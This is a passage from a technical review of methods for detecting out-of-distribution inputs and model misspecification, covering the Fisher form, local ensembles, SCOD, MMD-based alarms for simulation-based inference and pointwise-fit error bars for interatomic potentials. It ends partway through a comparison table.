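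These tests were also fairly easy, since most of the new images were noise, house numbers or resized photographs. They did not include the hard pairing of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100.

The regret's advantage is much smaller on classifiers trained on ImageNet. With photographs of scenes as the new data, its average AUROC is 0.833, against 0.831 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.781 for energy. Its miss rate is somewhat lower, at 61.6% compared with 66.9% for the softmax score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores, including the regret, and found none that was best overall.

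### Extending regret to all the weights

The refits can also be approximated for all the weights at once. As in the locally most powerful Bayesian test, adding one example to $n$ others raises the log-probability of its label $y$ by about $g_y^{\top}H^{-1}g_y/n$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $g_y$ is the log-likelihood gradient for that label. If this increase is small, summing over the labels gives

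$$\Gamma(x)\approx\frac1n\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,g_y^{\top}H^{-1}g_y=\frac1n\mathrm{Tr}\left(H^{-1}\mathcal{I}(x)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{I}(x)$ is the Fisher information of the single input.

The regret is approximately a score statistic averaged over the labels that are possible under the model. The same trace appeared in Ge and colleagues' result on how fast the extra loss on a new distribution shrinks when the model class is well-specified. When the class is misspecified, the predictions have a further error that the trace doesn't include.

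The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid storing and inverting $H$.

### The Fisher form

The cheapest option is to leave $H$ out. Martin and Elster (2020), in *Detecting unusual input to neural networks*, measure how much a small change of the weights in one direction $v$ would alter the predicted probabilities:

$$\mathcal{F}(x)=v^{\top}\mathcal{I}(x)\,v=\sum_y\frac{(D_v\,p(y\mid x))^2}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

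$D_v$ is the rate of change along $v$, the direction that most rapidly lowers the entropy of the prediction, making the network more certain of its answer. The result is called the Fisher form. The reasoning is that inputs similar to the training data have already shaped the weights, so they should have little left to change.

Computing it takes one backward pass to find $v$ and another forward pass, with slightly shifted weights, to get the rates of change. The method needs no training data and stores only one extra vector, with one entry per weight. But it doesn't account for how strongly the training data constrain each direction, so a large value can also come from weights with naturally large gradients.

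Martin and Elster compared the Fisher form, which uses a single network, with the entropy of the prediction, the entropy from a network with randomly deactivated units (dropout), and the average entropy from an ensemble of five networks. Inverting the green channel of landscape photographs reduced a network's accuracy from about 80% to 30%. The Fisher form and the ensemble detected the altered images with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for dropout and 0.63 for plain entropy. On credit card transactions outside the range of the training data, the Fisher form and the ensemble reached 0.70, while dropout and plain entropy reached 0.63.

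The hardest test used a cat-and-dog classifier trained without one kind of dog photograph, mostly those with dark backgrounds. After training, the network classified almost all the excluded dogs as cats (1% accuracy), with an average confidence of about 99%. All three entropy scores had AUROCs below 0.5, so they tended to rank these dogs as more familiar than the training images. The Fisher form's AUROC stayed well above 0.5 for much of training but began to fall after about 15 of the 20 epochs.

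The formula explains the decline. With two classes, a predicted probability $q$ and a logit $z$, the Fisher form equals

$$z^2\,[q(1-q)]^3\,\|\nabla_\theta z\|^4.$$

If the gradient of the logit stays the same, raising the confidence from 90% to 99% makes the Fisher form about 170 times smaller. It is also exactly zero at $q=0.5$, where the network is undecided. So, like the regret, it tends to miss confident errors, and it also misses inputs with evenly balanced predictions. Martin and Elster did their detailed analysis after 8 epochs of training, before the confidence had saturated, but an operator would normally deploy the finished network.

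### Local ensembles

Madras and colleagues use the Hessian to find weight changes that barely affect the fit to the training data. These changes lie along directions with eigenvalues near zero. Moving the weights along a direction with a large eigenvalue quickly raises the training loss. They call the networks reached by moving along the near-zero directions a local ensemble.

To see how this detects underdetermination, suppose a model has two features that are always equal in training, and the label is their sum. Doubling the first feature and ignoring the second fits just as well, so the Hessian has zero curvature in the direction $(1,-1)$. Moving the weights along this direction doesn't change the prediction for a new input $(3,3)$, but it does for $(1,3)$, where adding the features gives 4 and doubling the first gives 2.

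The score is the length of the part of the prediction's gradient that lies in the flat directions. If the columns of $U$ are the $m$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, then

$$\mathcal{E}_m(x)=\left\|(I-UU^{\top})\,\nabla_\theta\hat y(x)\right\|.$$

To first order, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction when the weights move at random in the flat directions. The locally most powerful Bayesian test instead keeps the Hessian's steep directions and discards the flat ones as noise. Madras and colleagues consider the flat directions the main evidence that a network is extrapolating. They also avoid dividing by near-zero eigenvalues, a step that makes methods based on $H^{-1}$ unstable.

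The method finds the Hessian's eigenvectors by Lanczos iteration. Starting from a random vector, the algorithm repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian and removes the components that lie along earlier vectors. In the space these vectors span, the Hessian reduces to a small matrix whose eigenvectors are easy to compute. Each step needs only a Hessian-vector product, and the iteration runs once, before the detector is used. Each new input then needs one gradient calculation and one projection.

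Memory is the main limit because every eigenvector has an entry for each weight. In the largest experiment, 3,000 eigenvectors of a network with 1.37 million weights would fill about 16 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Choosing $m$ is also difficult. If $m$ is too small, the score includes directions that the data constrain, and if it is too large, the score leaves out some directions that they don't. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) adopts the score for physics and repeats the warning that choosing $m$ is not trivial.

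On four small data sets, the score correlated with how much 20 separately trained networks disagreed, with coefficients between 0.50 and 0.87. It also outperformed three nearest-neighbour distances in a test modelled on the two-feature problem, where a linear relationship between features held in training but failed in some of the new data.

Results on photographs of faces were less consistent. Madras and colleagues chose training images in which a label always coincided with another attribute. For instance, every man wore glasses and no woman did. Rules based on sex and on glasses therefore fit the training data equally well. On new images that broke the pattern, the network trained to recognise men was wrong 98% of the time, so it had evidently learned to look for glasses. The model class may well contain the right rule, in which case this is underdetermination without misspecification.

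The table gives AUROCs for detecting the images that broke the pattern. One version of the score uses the gradient of the prediction. The other computes the gradient of the loss for each possible label and takes the smallest value.

| Label and attribute | Maximum softmax | Loss gradient | Prediction gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, glasses | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Male, hat | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
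| Attractive, glasses | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Neither version works in every case, and an operator can't know in advance which one to use. The loss-gradient version closely follows the maximum softmax probability because the gradient of the loss contains a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident. The results are probably also weak because the score examines only small changes around one trained network. A network that had learned to recognise men might have entirely different weights, and Madras and colleagues acknowledge that full ensembles can capture such alternatives but their method cannot.

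### Sketching the Fisher information

Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, come closest to computing the full trace. Their method, SCOD, replaces the Hessian with $\bar{\mathcal{I}}$, the average Fisher information of the $n$ training inputs, and adds a constant to the diagonal so that the inverse exists:

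$$\mathrm{Unc}(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[\mathcal{I}(x)\left(n\bar{\mathcal{I}}+\tfrac{1}{2\epsilon^2}I\right)^{-1}\right].$$

They derive this from Bayesian statistics as the expected change in the prediction when the weights vary within the range that the data and a prior of width $\epsilon$ allow. Apart from the factor of one half and the added constant, it is the approximate regret over all the weights.

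Only the largest eigenvalues of $\bar{\mathcal{I}}$ matter much, and SCOD estimates them by matrix sketching. It multiplies each training input's Fisher information by thin random matrices, adds the result to a running total and discards the input. After one pass through the training data, it recovers the leading eigenvectors from the total. Keeping $k$ eigenvectors requires a sketch of about $6k+4$ numbers per weight. For an image network with 11 million weights, keeping seven eigenvectors required a sketch of about 2 gigabytes, and processing 30,000 training images took less than half an hour.

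For a new input, SCOD runs one backward pass per network output, then subtracts the part of the gradients that lies along the stored eigenvectors. The table gives AUROCs for three regression tasks, followed by two classification tasks.

| Task | SCOD, all layers | SCOD, last layers | Local ensembles | Five networks | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | none |
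| Angle of a rotated digit | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | none |
| Aircraft position on a runway | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | none |
| Digits 0 to 4 | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.958 |
| Five classes of CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.919 | not tested | 0.922 |

SCOD is most useful for networks that predict numbers, because they often output a single value with no softmax score or other measure of confidence. On the runway task, the last-layers version performed as well as the five networks without requiring any extra networks to be trained, and it took 7 milliseconds per image instead of 31.

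For classifiers, SCOD adds little. On CIFAR-10, the version that used all layers did worse than the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The last-layers version scored one point higher than the entropy but took 57 milliseconds per image instead of 11. The comparison with local ensembles is somewhat unfair to them, since Sharma and colleagues gave them only 20 eigenvectors on CIFAR-10 and 14 on the runway task.

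The best choice of layers depends on the kind of out-of-distribution data. When Sharma and colleagues used the other five CIFAR-10 classes as the new data, the final layer alone did best. For house numbers and other photographs, it was best to use more than the final layer but less than the whole network. They suspect that early layers detect generic patterns common to most natural images, so including them makes out-of-distribution inputs harder to detect.

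They also checked whether SCOD catches wrong predictions. On the runway task, they counted an image as a failure if the network's error exceeded a threshold, and SCOD separated failures from successes almost perfectly. The network had trained only on morning images, but the test images covered the whole day, so the large errors probably came mostly from afternoon shadows it had never seen. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SCOD would catch errors on familiar inputs.

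## Simulation-based inference: an alarm for networks trained on a wrong simulator

Scientists can often simulate a process without being able to calculate the probability of a given output. An epidemic simulator takes an infection rate and a recovery rate, draws random numbers to decide who infects whom, and returns daily case counts. Simulation-based inference works in reverse, estimating the rates from real case counts. A neural network can learn to do this from simulated examples alone. If the simulator leaves out something important, the real data may look unlike anything the network was trained on.

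*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) introduces a misspecification measure, an alarm for this situation that is trained into the network.

### How a network learns to invert a simulator

A simulator computes a data set $x=g(\theta,\xi)$ from parameters $\theta$ and random noise $\xi$. The parameters come from a prior distribution, which describes which values are plausible before we see any data. The goal is to infer the posterior $p(\theta\mid x)$, the distribution of the parameters given the data.

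Two networks share the work. A summary network $h_\psi$ compresses each data set, such as 100 reaction times or 50 days of case counts, into a fixed number of summary statistics. An inference network turns these into an approximate posterior $q_\phi(\theta\mid h_\psi(x))$. Both train on simulated pairs of parameters and data by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,x}\left[-\log q_\phi(\theta\mid h_\psi(x))\right].$$

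Training is slow, but each new data set then takes only one pass through the networks. The usual alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), explores the posterior in many small random steps and must start over for each data set. Schmitt and colleagues cite a study that applied networks to more than a million data sets, for which MCMC would have taken years.

The two methods fail differently when the simulator is wrong. With enough data, MCMC finds the pseudo-true parameter, which *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes as wrong but interpretable. The network has no such guarantee, because the loss above averages only over simulated data. With a wrong simulator, its answer may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update, according to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods.

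A poorly trained network can fail even when the simulator is perfect. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) points out that researchers often have to trade simulator accuracy against the number of training examples, since more accurate simulators run more slowly.

### Misspecification as a distance

White's definition asks whether some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution. Schmitt and colleagues replace this with a distance between all the data that the simulator produces, averaged over the prior, and the real data. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the simulator with its prior, $p^*$ the real distribution and $\vartheta$ a threshold, the model is well-specified when

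$$\mathbb{D}\left[p(x\mid\mathcal{M})\,\|\,p^*(x)\right]<\vartheta,$$

and misspecified otherwise.

The prior is therefore part of the model. Suppose an epidemic simulator is perfect except that its prior rarely produces infection rates above 0.5, and the true rate is 0.7. Under White's definition, the model is well-specified because the simulator can be run with a rate of 0.7. Under the new definition, it can be misspecified, and reasonably so, because the network was trained on few examples with such a high rate and may estimate it badly.

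The definition therefore combines whether the input is unfamiliar with whether the model is wrong, which are separate questions for a classifier. Taken literally, the definition even counts a real epidemic with one fixed infection rate as a mismatch, because the simulator varies the rate.

For the distance, Schmitt and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $\kappa(x,y)$, a function that measures how similar two points are. With $x,x'$ drawn from one distribution and $y,y'$ from the other,

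$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,y)].$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the last is the similarity between them. With a suitable kernel, the result is zero only if the distributions are equal. We can estimate it from samples without knowing either density, which suits simulators.

With the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, the squared MMD between two Gaussians with variance 1 is 0.18 if their means differ by 1, 0.90 if they differ by 3, and 1.15 if they differ by 10. It stays at 1.15 for larger differences because points from the two Gaussians are already completely dissimilar under the kernel. The kernel's width determines which differences affect the MMD. Schmitt and colleagues add up Gaussian kernels of several widths, and they got essentially the same results with a different family of kernels.

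### Training the summaries to be Gaussian

Comparing raw data sets would be difficult, since they can be large and vary in length. Schmitt and colleagues compare the summary statistics instead. They add a term to the training loss that pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard Gaussian distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,x}\left[-\log q_\phi(\theta\mid h_\psi(x))\right]+\gamma\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\left[p(h_\psi(x)\mid\mathcal{M})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right].$$

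The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. In principle, the network can reshape its summaries to suit this term without discarding information. In the experiments, the posteriors remained accurate when the simulator was right.

The test then has four steps:

1. Simulate many new data sets, say 1,000, and store their summaries.
2. Simulate further groups of $N$ data sets, where $N$ is the number of real ones, and compute the MMD between each group and the stored summaries. These values form the null distribution.
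3. Take the 95th percentile as the threshold, for a false alarm rate of 5%.
4. Compute the MMD between the real summaries and the stored ones, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

Real data are needed only at the last step. A simulator can supply as many in-distribution examples as computing resources allow, whereas an image classifier has to be calibrated on a limited set of held-out photographs. The null hypothesis is that the real and simulated distributions are equal, so the threshold reflects chance variation, not how large an error would have to be to matter. With enough real data sets, the test would reject a simulator even for a harmless error if it changes the distribution of the summaries.

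The MMD estimate also can't be interpreted without knowing $N$, the number of real data sets. It compares each real data set with itself as well as with the others, which inflates the result for small $N$. In the epidemic experiment, data from the correct simulator had a median MMD of 3.70 for one data set, 2.61 for two and 1.66 for five. The threshold therefore has to use the same $N$ as the real data.

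For a single data set, the first two terms of the MMD are constant, so the test depends only on the average similarity to the stored summaries. If those summaries are Gaussian, the similarity falls steadily with distance from the centre, so the test flags data sets whose summaries lie far out. Like the score test, it misses a data set whose summary lies exactly at the centre, where similarity is highest, however improbable such a summary is.

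Apart from the simulations, the method takes little computation. With a batch of 64 examples, the extra loss term needs about 12,000 kernel evaluations per kernel width, which is negligible compared with the passes through the networks. Storing 1,000 summaries of 192 numbers each takes less than a megabyte. A new data set needs one pass through the summary network, which inference requires anyway, and 1,000 kernel evaluations per width. Simulating the null distribution takes the most computation. For their slow epidemic simulator, Schmitt and colleagues resampled 1,000 stored runs instead of making new ones.

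### Why the posterior can look healthy

A wrong model can produce an ordinary-looking posterior, so the more obvious check of inspecting the posterior itself can miss the problem. In the earlier Gaussian model, with an unknown mean and a variance fixed at 1, 100 observations give a bell-shaped posterior for the mean with a standard deviation of about 0.1, whatever the data look like. If the real variance is 4, the true uncertainty is twice as large, but the curve's shape doesn't show this.

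Posterior predictive checks draw parameters from the posterior, run the simulator with them, and compare the output with the real data. In this example, comparing the spread would reveal the fault. But the check requires new simulations for every data set, and it depends on the network's posterior being right. Schmitt and colleagues consider it only an indirect measure of misspecification, because a mismatch might come from the simulator or from the network. They instead test the summaries before the inference network uses them.

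Another option is to train several networks in the same way and compare their posteriors. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni, 2025) measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each pair. Large divergences on real data can indicate a wrong simulator, though they also appear when the networks were trained on too few simulations. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) supports the idea with a real case, in which networks with similar losses on simulated data gave widely varying posteriors for real galaxies. The same analysis had given biased estimates on test data from other simulators.

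This check needs several trained networks, but disagreement between their posteriors is more direct evidence that the answer can't be trusted than an outlying summary is. Agreement is less informative, since networks trained on the same wrong simulator may make the same error.

### Two summaries or four

The simplest experiment shows that the choice of summary statistics largely determines what the alarm can detect. Each data set contained 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, and the network had to infer the two means. Schmitt and colleagues then changed the prior or the variance of the points, or replaced some points with noise from a different distribution.

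With two summaries, the test detected the changes of prior but missed the wrong variance and the added noise. Inferring two means requires only two averages, which contain little information about spread. Across data sets, each average has a variance of 1 from the prior plus a hundredth of the variance of the points. Quadrupling the variance of the points therefore raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.04, which is very hard to detect.

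With four summaries, the test detected all three kinds of fault. But the posterior error, measured against the exact solution, also grew when the variance or the noise was wrong, whereas the network with two summaries had stayed fairly accurate in those cases. The extra summaries that make these faults detectable probably also cause the larger error, because they respond to features that don't matter for the means and take values the inference network was not trained on.

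Schmitt and colleagues suggest using many summaries when detecting faults is the priority and few when robustness is. The choice is awkward because someone who needs an alarm usually wants reliable estimates too. A separate network for detection might avoid the conflict, but it would no longer test the summaries that the estimate uses.

They also give an example of misspecification that no amount of data would expose. A model assumes that two observations share the same mean and each have variance 2, so the network keeps only their average. The true variances are 1 and 3. The average has a variance of $(2+2)/4=1$ under the model and $(1+3)/4=1$ in reality, so the summaries have identical distributions. An alarm based on the summaries implies that the real data differ from the model's, but the data can also differ without raising an alarm.

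The fault does little harm here because the average is as accurate as the model predicts, although giving more weight to the better observation would have reduced the variance to 0.75. A classifier that gives cats and dogs the same features has a similar blind spot, but the consequences are worse.

### Tumours, reaction times and handwritten digits

A more realistic test used a model of tumour tissue with cancer cells and stromal (connective tissue) cells. The network inferred three rates that govern cell numbers, using four summaries that earlier researchers had hand-designed. These were the counts of both cell types and the average and maximum distance from a stromal cell to the nearest cancer cell. Schmitt and colleagues added only a small network that made the four numbers Gaussian. To create a fault, they simulated necrosis (the death of cells in parts of the tumour), which the training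 model leaves out. With a 75% chance of necrosis at each susceptible place, the power was essentially 1.

Detecting a fault is more useful if the fault indicates a bad estimate. To check this, they used the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one of two answers builds up randomly until it reaches a threshold. Its five parameters describe the speed of the build-up, the thresholds and the time not spent on the decision. They replaced 10% of the reaction times in 100 simulated data sets with fast guesses, very slow responses or a mixture. They then ran MCMC on the same data to get a reference posterior, and again used the MMD to measure how far the network's posterior was from it.

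| Contamination | Posterior error (median) | MMD of the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Both | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The two columns rank the conditions in the same order, so the alarm tracks the network's error here. But there are only four conditions, and the error varied within each. With slow responses, 95% of the posterior errors lay between 0.23 and 1.01, which overlaps the range for clean data (0.13 to 0.56).

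The reference posterior is also wrong about the person's actual decision process, because MCMC used the same wrong model, which does not allow for guessing. The experiment therefore measures how far the network departs from correct inference under that model, but not the error that the model would cause even with correct inference.

An experiment with handwritten digits did compare the estimates with the true values. A generative network served as the simulator, and a second network learned to infer 20 features of writing style from images of the digits 0 to 4. On new images of these digits, the MMD was 0.02 and the root-mean-square error was 0.11. On the digits 5 to 9, which were absent from training, the MMD rose to 3.5–5.7 and the error to 0.75–0.99.

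Among these new digits, a larger MMD did not reliably mean a larger error. The digit 9 had the largest MMD but the smallest error. The MMD was even less reliable for comparing networks. For extreme writing styles, the inference network that also received the digit's label had an MMD of 0.17 and an error of 0.90, while the one without the label had an MMD of 1.59 and an error of only 0.42. The alarm still worked in all these cases.

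### One epidemic is a small sample

The most ambitious experiment used a model of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany, with 192 learned summaries. Schmitt and colleagues simulated epidemics from three altered versions of the model, each with a part removed. The table gives the power of the test at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Part removed | One data set | Two data sets | Five data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
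| Public interventions | 0.998 | 0.958 | about 1 |
| Observation model | 0.789 | 0.804 | about 1 |
| Carriers of the disease | 0.631 | 0.690 | about 1 |

The 0.998 is doubtful because power should rise with more data, not fall, and because with one data set the MMD values for this version were closer to the correct model's than those for the other two versions. The result for five data sets looks reliable, since the distributions hardly overlap.

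They then applied the test to Germany's reported figures from March 1 to April 21, 2020. The MMD was well below the threshold, and they concluded that the model was well-specified for this period. That conclusion is too strong. Germany provides only one data set, and the first column shows that with one data set the test misses the wrong treatment of carriers 37% of the time. It would miss smaller errors in the model more often.

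Five data sets from the same process would solve the problem, and a laboratory can easily collect them by repeating an experiment. Data from five countries might not solve it, because their epidemics could differ in ways that the simulator has to represent.

### Checking the observations within a data set

Many single data sets contain a lot of evidence about the model that the comparison of summaries ignores. Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, use the individual observations. Their method trains a second network to predict, from a data set's summary $s$, what the observations should look like. It then compares this prediction with the actual observations $x_1,\dots,x_N$:

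$$\left\|\mu(s)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}z(x_n)\right\|^2.$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of the values of 512 random waves at $x$, and $\mu(s)$ is the predicted average of $z(x)$. Products of these waves approximate a Gaussian kernel, so the formula approximates the squared MMD without comparing every pair of observations.

This test comes closer to White's question than the earlier one, because it checks whether the observations fit the summary computed from them rather than whether the data set is typical of everything the simulator produces. For the Gaussian whose variance is 4 instead of 1, the summary would predict the right average but the wrong spread, and the observations would show the difference. An unusual but valid parameter should not raise an alarm if the second network has learned to predict the data that parameter produces. The method requires many independent observations in each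 data set, which a single epidemic does not provide.

Khoo and colleagues hold back 5% of the training simulations to set the alarm threshold. In their Gaussian experiment, this held-back set contains 2,500 data sets, enough to keep the actual false alarm rate within about one percentage point of the nominal 5%. If the alarm sounds, the method searches for the summary whose predicted observations best match the real ones and passes it to the original inference network, which does not need retraining. The search is a fast optimisation over a few numbers. If the alarm does not sound, the method keeps the original summary.

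The test's power depends on how far the contamination lies from the rest of the data. Khoo and colleagues replaced a fifth of the observations with outliers at increasing distances. The test often missed the nearest outliers. The posterior error grew with distance until the outliers were far enough away for the test to detect them, and then it dropped suddenly.

Nearby outliers can still distort the posterior. Suppose the true mean is 1 in each coordinate and a fifth of the 100 points move to either +1 or −1 in both coordinates. No replaced value is more than two standard deviations from the mean in either coordinate, but the expected average falls from 1 to 0.8, a drop of two posterior standard deviations. A network that relied on the average would therefore produce a confident but wrong posterior.

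Far outliers are easier to handle because the MMD stops growing once points are completely dissimilar, so a few extreme values can't dominate the search for a better summary. Khoo and colleagues prove that a very small amount of contamination, however extreme, changes the posterior only in proportion to that amount. The corrected posteriors were also better than the uncorrected ones on microscope images partly replaced by noise. But in an epidemic model with delayed weekend reporting, training the inference network with deliberate errors worked better than the correction. The correction's advantage also shrank as the observations gained more dimensions.

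### From local distortions to a global check

An alarm based on one distance can't tell a scientist what to repair. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, run many specific tests at once. They distort the simulator's output in chosen ways, for example by adding a bump at one position, and train a network to distinguish distorted from undistorted data. For distortion $i$, this gives an estimate of the likelihood ratio

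$$t_i(x)=-2\ln\frac{p(x\mid H_0)}{p(x\mid H_i)},$$

where $H_0$ is the original simulator and $H_i$ the distorted one. A large value favours the distortion. Comparing it with the values for simulated undistorted data gives a p-value.

The sum of the statistics tests for many small faults at once. When the noise is Gaussian and the distortion barely affects the fitted parameters, each $t_i$ becomes the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the distortion, plus a constant. Engineers use this ratio to search for a known signal in noise. Under the same conditions, if each distortion affects one measurement and the noise is independent, the sum becomes the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of overall fit.

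An example shows why both are useful. Suppose a signal consists of 100 measurements with noise of standard deviation 1, and the simulator leaves out a flat bump that raises 21 of them by one standard deviation each. The bump raises the chi-squared statistic by 21 on average, which is 1.5 times the statistic's standard deviation. A test for a bump of the right width and position has a signal-to-noise ratio of $\sqrt{21}\approx4.6$ and would detect it easily. The chi-squared statistic would do better for small errors scattered over all the measurements.

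Running many tests also produces many false alarms. In their demonstration, Anau Montel and colleagues ran 303 tests: three widths of bump at each of 100 positions, plus three summed tests. At the 5% level, about 15 of these would reject a correct simulator. They therefore take the smallest p-value and calculate how often data simulated from the original model produce a smallest p-value at least as low. This fraction is a global p-value that accounts for the number of tests and the overlap between neighbouring ones. The method correctly identified the width and position of an added bump.

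They also applied it to GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected. Using data from one of the two detectors, they looked for errors in single time steps and in stretches of 11 steps. The global p-values were a few tenths, so they found no sign of a fault in the standard signal model.

The approach gives an interpretable answer, but someone has to choose the distortions, and the network needs an output for each. When there are too many distortions, Anau Montel and colleagues suggest testing the overall fit or a few summaries instead. The approach may miss a fault unlike any of the chosen distortions.

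### Detectable errors and harmful errors

Physicists have dealt with wrong simulators for decades. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) reviews what that experience means for machine learning and concludes that "no single diagnostic is sufficient". One reason is that whether an error can be detected doesn't determine whether it is harmful. The cases below illustrate errors of all four kinds, detectable or not and harmful or not, when the goal is to estimate a parameter.

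| | Estimate badly affected | Estimate hardly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Test detects the error | Fast guesses among reaction times | Observations take two values instead of following a Gaussian, with the right mean and variance |
| Test misses the error | Outliers close to the other observations | Variances of 1 and 3 instead of 2 and 2 |

Whether the misspecification in the top right case matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. If the observations are always one unit above or below the mean, their average is as accurate as the Gaussian model predicts, but the model would be useless for predicting the next observation. A test that uses only the data therefore can't classify the misspecification as harmless or serious.

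Cruz-Martinez and colleagues define misspecification more strictly than White does, requiring a well-specified model to also have the right causal structure. Under this definition, a simulator could reproduce every observable distribution and still be misspecified, and no test on those observations would reveal the error. This matters when someone uses the model to predict the effect of a change that isn't in the existing data, such as closing schools.

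Schmitt and colleagues also distinguish misspecification from rarity. Black hole mergers are rare, but physicists observe them about as often as theory predicts, so they are evidence for the theory. The single-data-set version of the alarm can't make this distinction, because one unusual data set looks the same whether it is a rare case that the simulator correctly predicts or a sign that the simulator is wrong. Schmitt and colleagues regard this as partly an advantage. A network trains on few rare cases and may handle them badly, so a warning can be useful even when the simulator is right.

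Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of test. Measures of fit such as the MMD compare real data with simulations, and their results depend on choices such as the kernel. Splitting the data along a meaningful boundary tests whether a model that fits one part also fits the other. In the best-known example, the expansion rate of the universe inferred from the oldest observable light disagrees with the rate measured from nearer objects. Physicists still debate whether the theory or the measurements are wrong, which shows how hard it can be to find the cause of an alarm.

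The third kind, closure testing, checks whether the analysis recovers the known parameters of artificial data. Schmitt and colleagues generated such data from deliberately altered simulators, which let them measure both the alarm's response and the damage to the inference. An operator can use this method to find out in advance which harmful simulator errors the alarm would miss, but only among the errors someone has thought to test.

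## Error bars for models known to be wrong: interatomic potentials

An interatomic potential is a formula or network that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Materials scientists fit potentials to quantum-mechanical calculations, which are too slow to simulate many atoms for long. Here the quantum calculation counts as the truth and the potential fails to reproduce it fully, whereas in simulation-based inference the simulator itself might misrepresent reality.

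*Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) explains why misspecification is the main source of error in interatomic potentials. Repeating a quantum calculation gives almost the same answer, so the labels have hardly any noise. Training points usually far outnumber parameters, so lack of data explains little of the error. The remaining error comes from what the model class cannot express, often because researchers keep the model simple to make simulations fast.

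The low noise also makes misspecification easier to detect, because any error left after the best possible fit is evidence that the model class is wrong. The hard part is turning those errors into error bars for new predictions.

### Why the usual error bars vanish

Bayesian uncertainty shrinks with more data even if the model is wrong, as with the line fitted to the parabola $y=x^2$. When the labels have no noise, the error bars are too small even within the training range. The best line, $y=x-\tfrac16$, is off by 0.083 in the middle of that range and 0.167 at the ends, and standard Bayesian regression treats these errors as noise with a standard deviation of 0.075. At $x=1$, it gives the line's height a standard deviation of 0.015 with 100 points and 0.0015 with 10,000. The actual error there stays at 0.167, which is 11 standard deviations with 100 points and 112 with 10,000.

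Adding the estimated noise to the interval widens it but wrongly treats the error as random. Random errors would mostly cancel if we averaged 100 predictions near $x=1$, but the line is too low at every one of those inputs, so its error would remain in the average.

Ensembles have the same weakness. Fitting many lines to random subsets of the data would give nearly identical lines. Neural networks in an ensemble do give different predictions, mainly because training can end at different minima of the loss, but Swinburne and Perez argue that these differences have no clear relation to the true error.

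### One fit for every training point

Their alternative starts from what a distribution $\pi$ over parameters is supposed to achieve. Bayesian inference, with plenty of data, favours parameter settings that each have a low loss. The quantity that matters for prediction is the loss of the averaged prediction:

$$\mathcal{G}[\pi]=-\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\log\int f(y\mid x;\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta\right].$$

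Putting all the probability on the single best setting minimises the average loss of individual settings, but it can be a very poor choice for $\mathcal{G}$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, the best line misses the point at $x=0.5$ by 0.083, which adds about 3,470 to the loss there. Moving 1% of the probability to lines that pass through the point would reduce this penalty to about $\log 100\approx4.6$. As the noise goes to zero, the penalty for using only the best line grows without limit, while the penalty after moving 1% stays the same.

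This gives the coverage condition that, for each training point, $\pi$ must put some probability on settings that reproduce that point exactly. Swinburne and Perez call the settings that fit a given point its pointwise optimal parameter set, or POPS. In a misspecified class, no setting belongs to all of these sets, so $\pi$ must keep a nonzero width however much data there is.

Many lines pass through any one point, and the method picks the one with the lowest loss on the whole training set. For a model that is linear in its features $\phi(x)$, a formula gives this fit directly:

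$$\theta_i=\theta^*+\frac{r_i}{h_i}A\,\phi(x_i),\qquad A=\left(\frac1N\sum_j\phi(x_j)\phi(x_j)^{\top}\right)^{-1},\qquad h_i=\phi(x_i)^{\top}A\,\phi(x_i).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the ordinary least-squares fit, $r_i$ is its error at training point $i$, and $h_i$ measures how unusual the point's features are. The closed-form regret uses the same measure but, unlike POPS, ignores the training errors, so it cannot detect a wrong model.

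For the parabola, the line chosen for $x=0$ is $y=0.75x$, and the line for $x=1$ is $y=1.25x-0.25$. The table compares the range of all such lines with the Bayesian interval for 100 points.

| Input | Truth | Best line | Bayesian, two standard deviations | Range of pointwise fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
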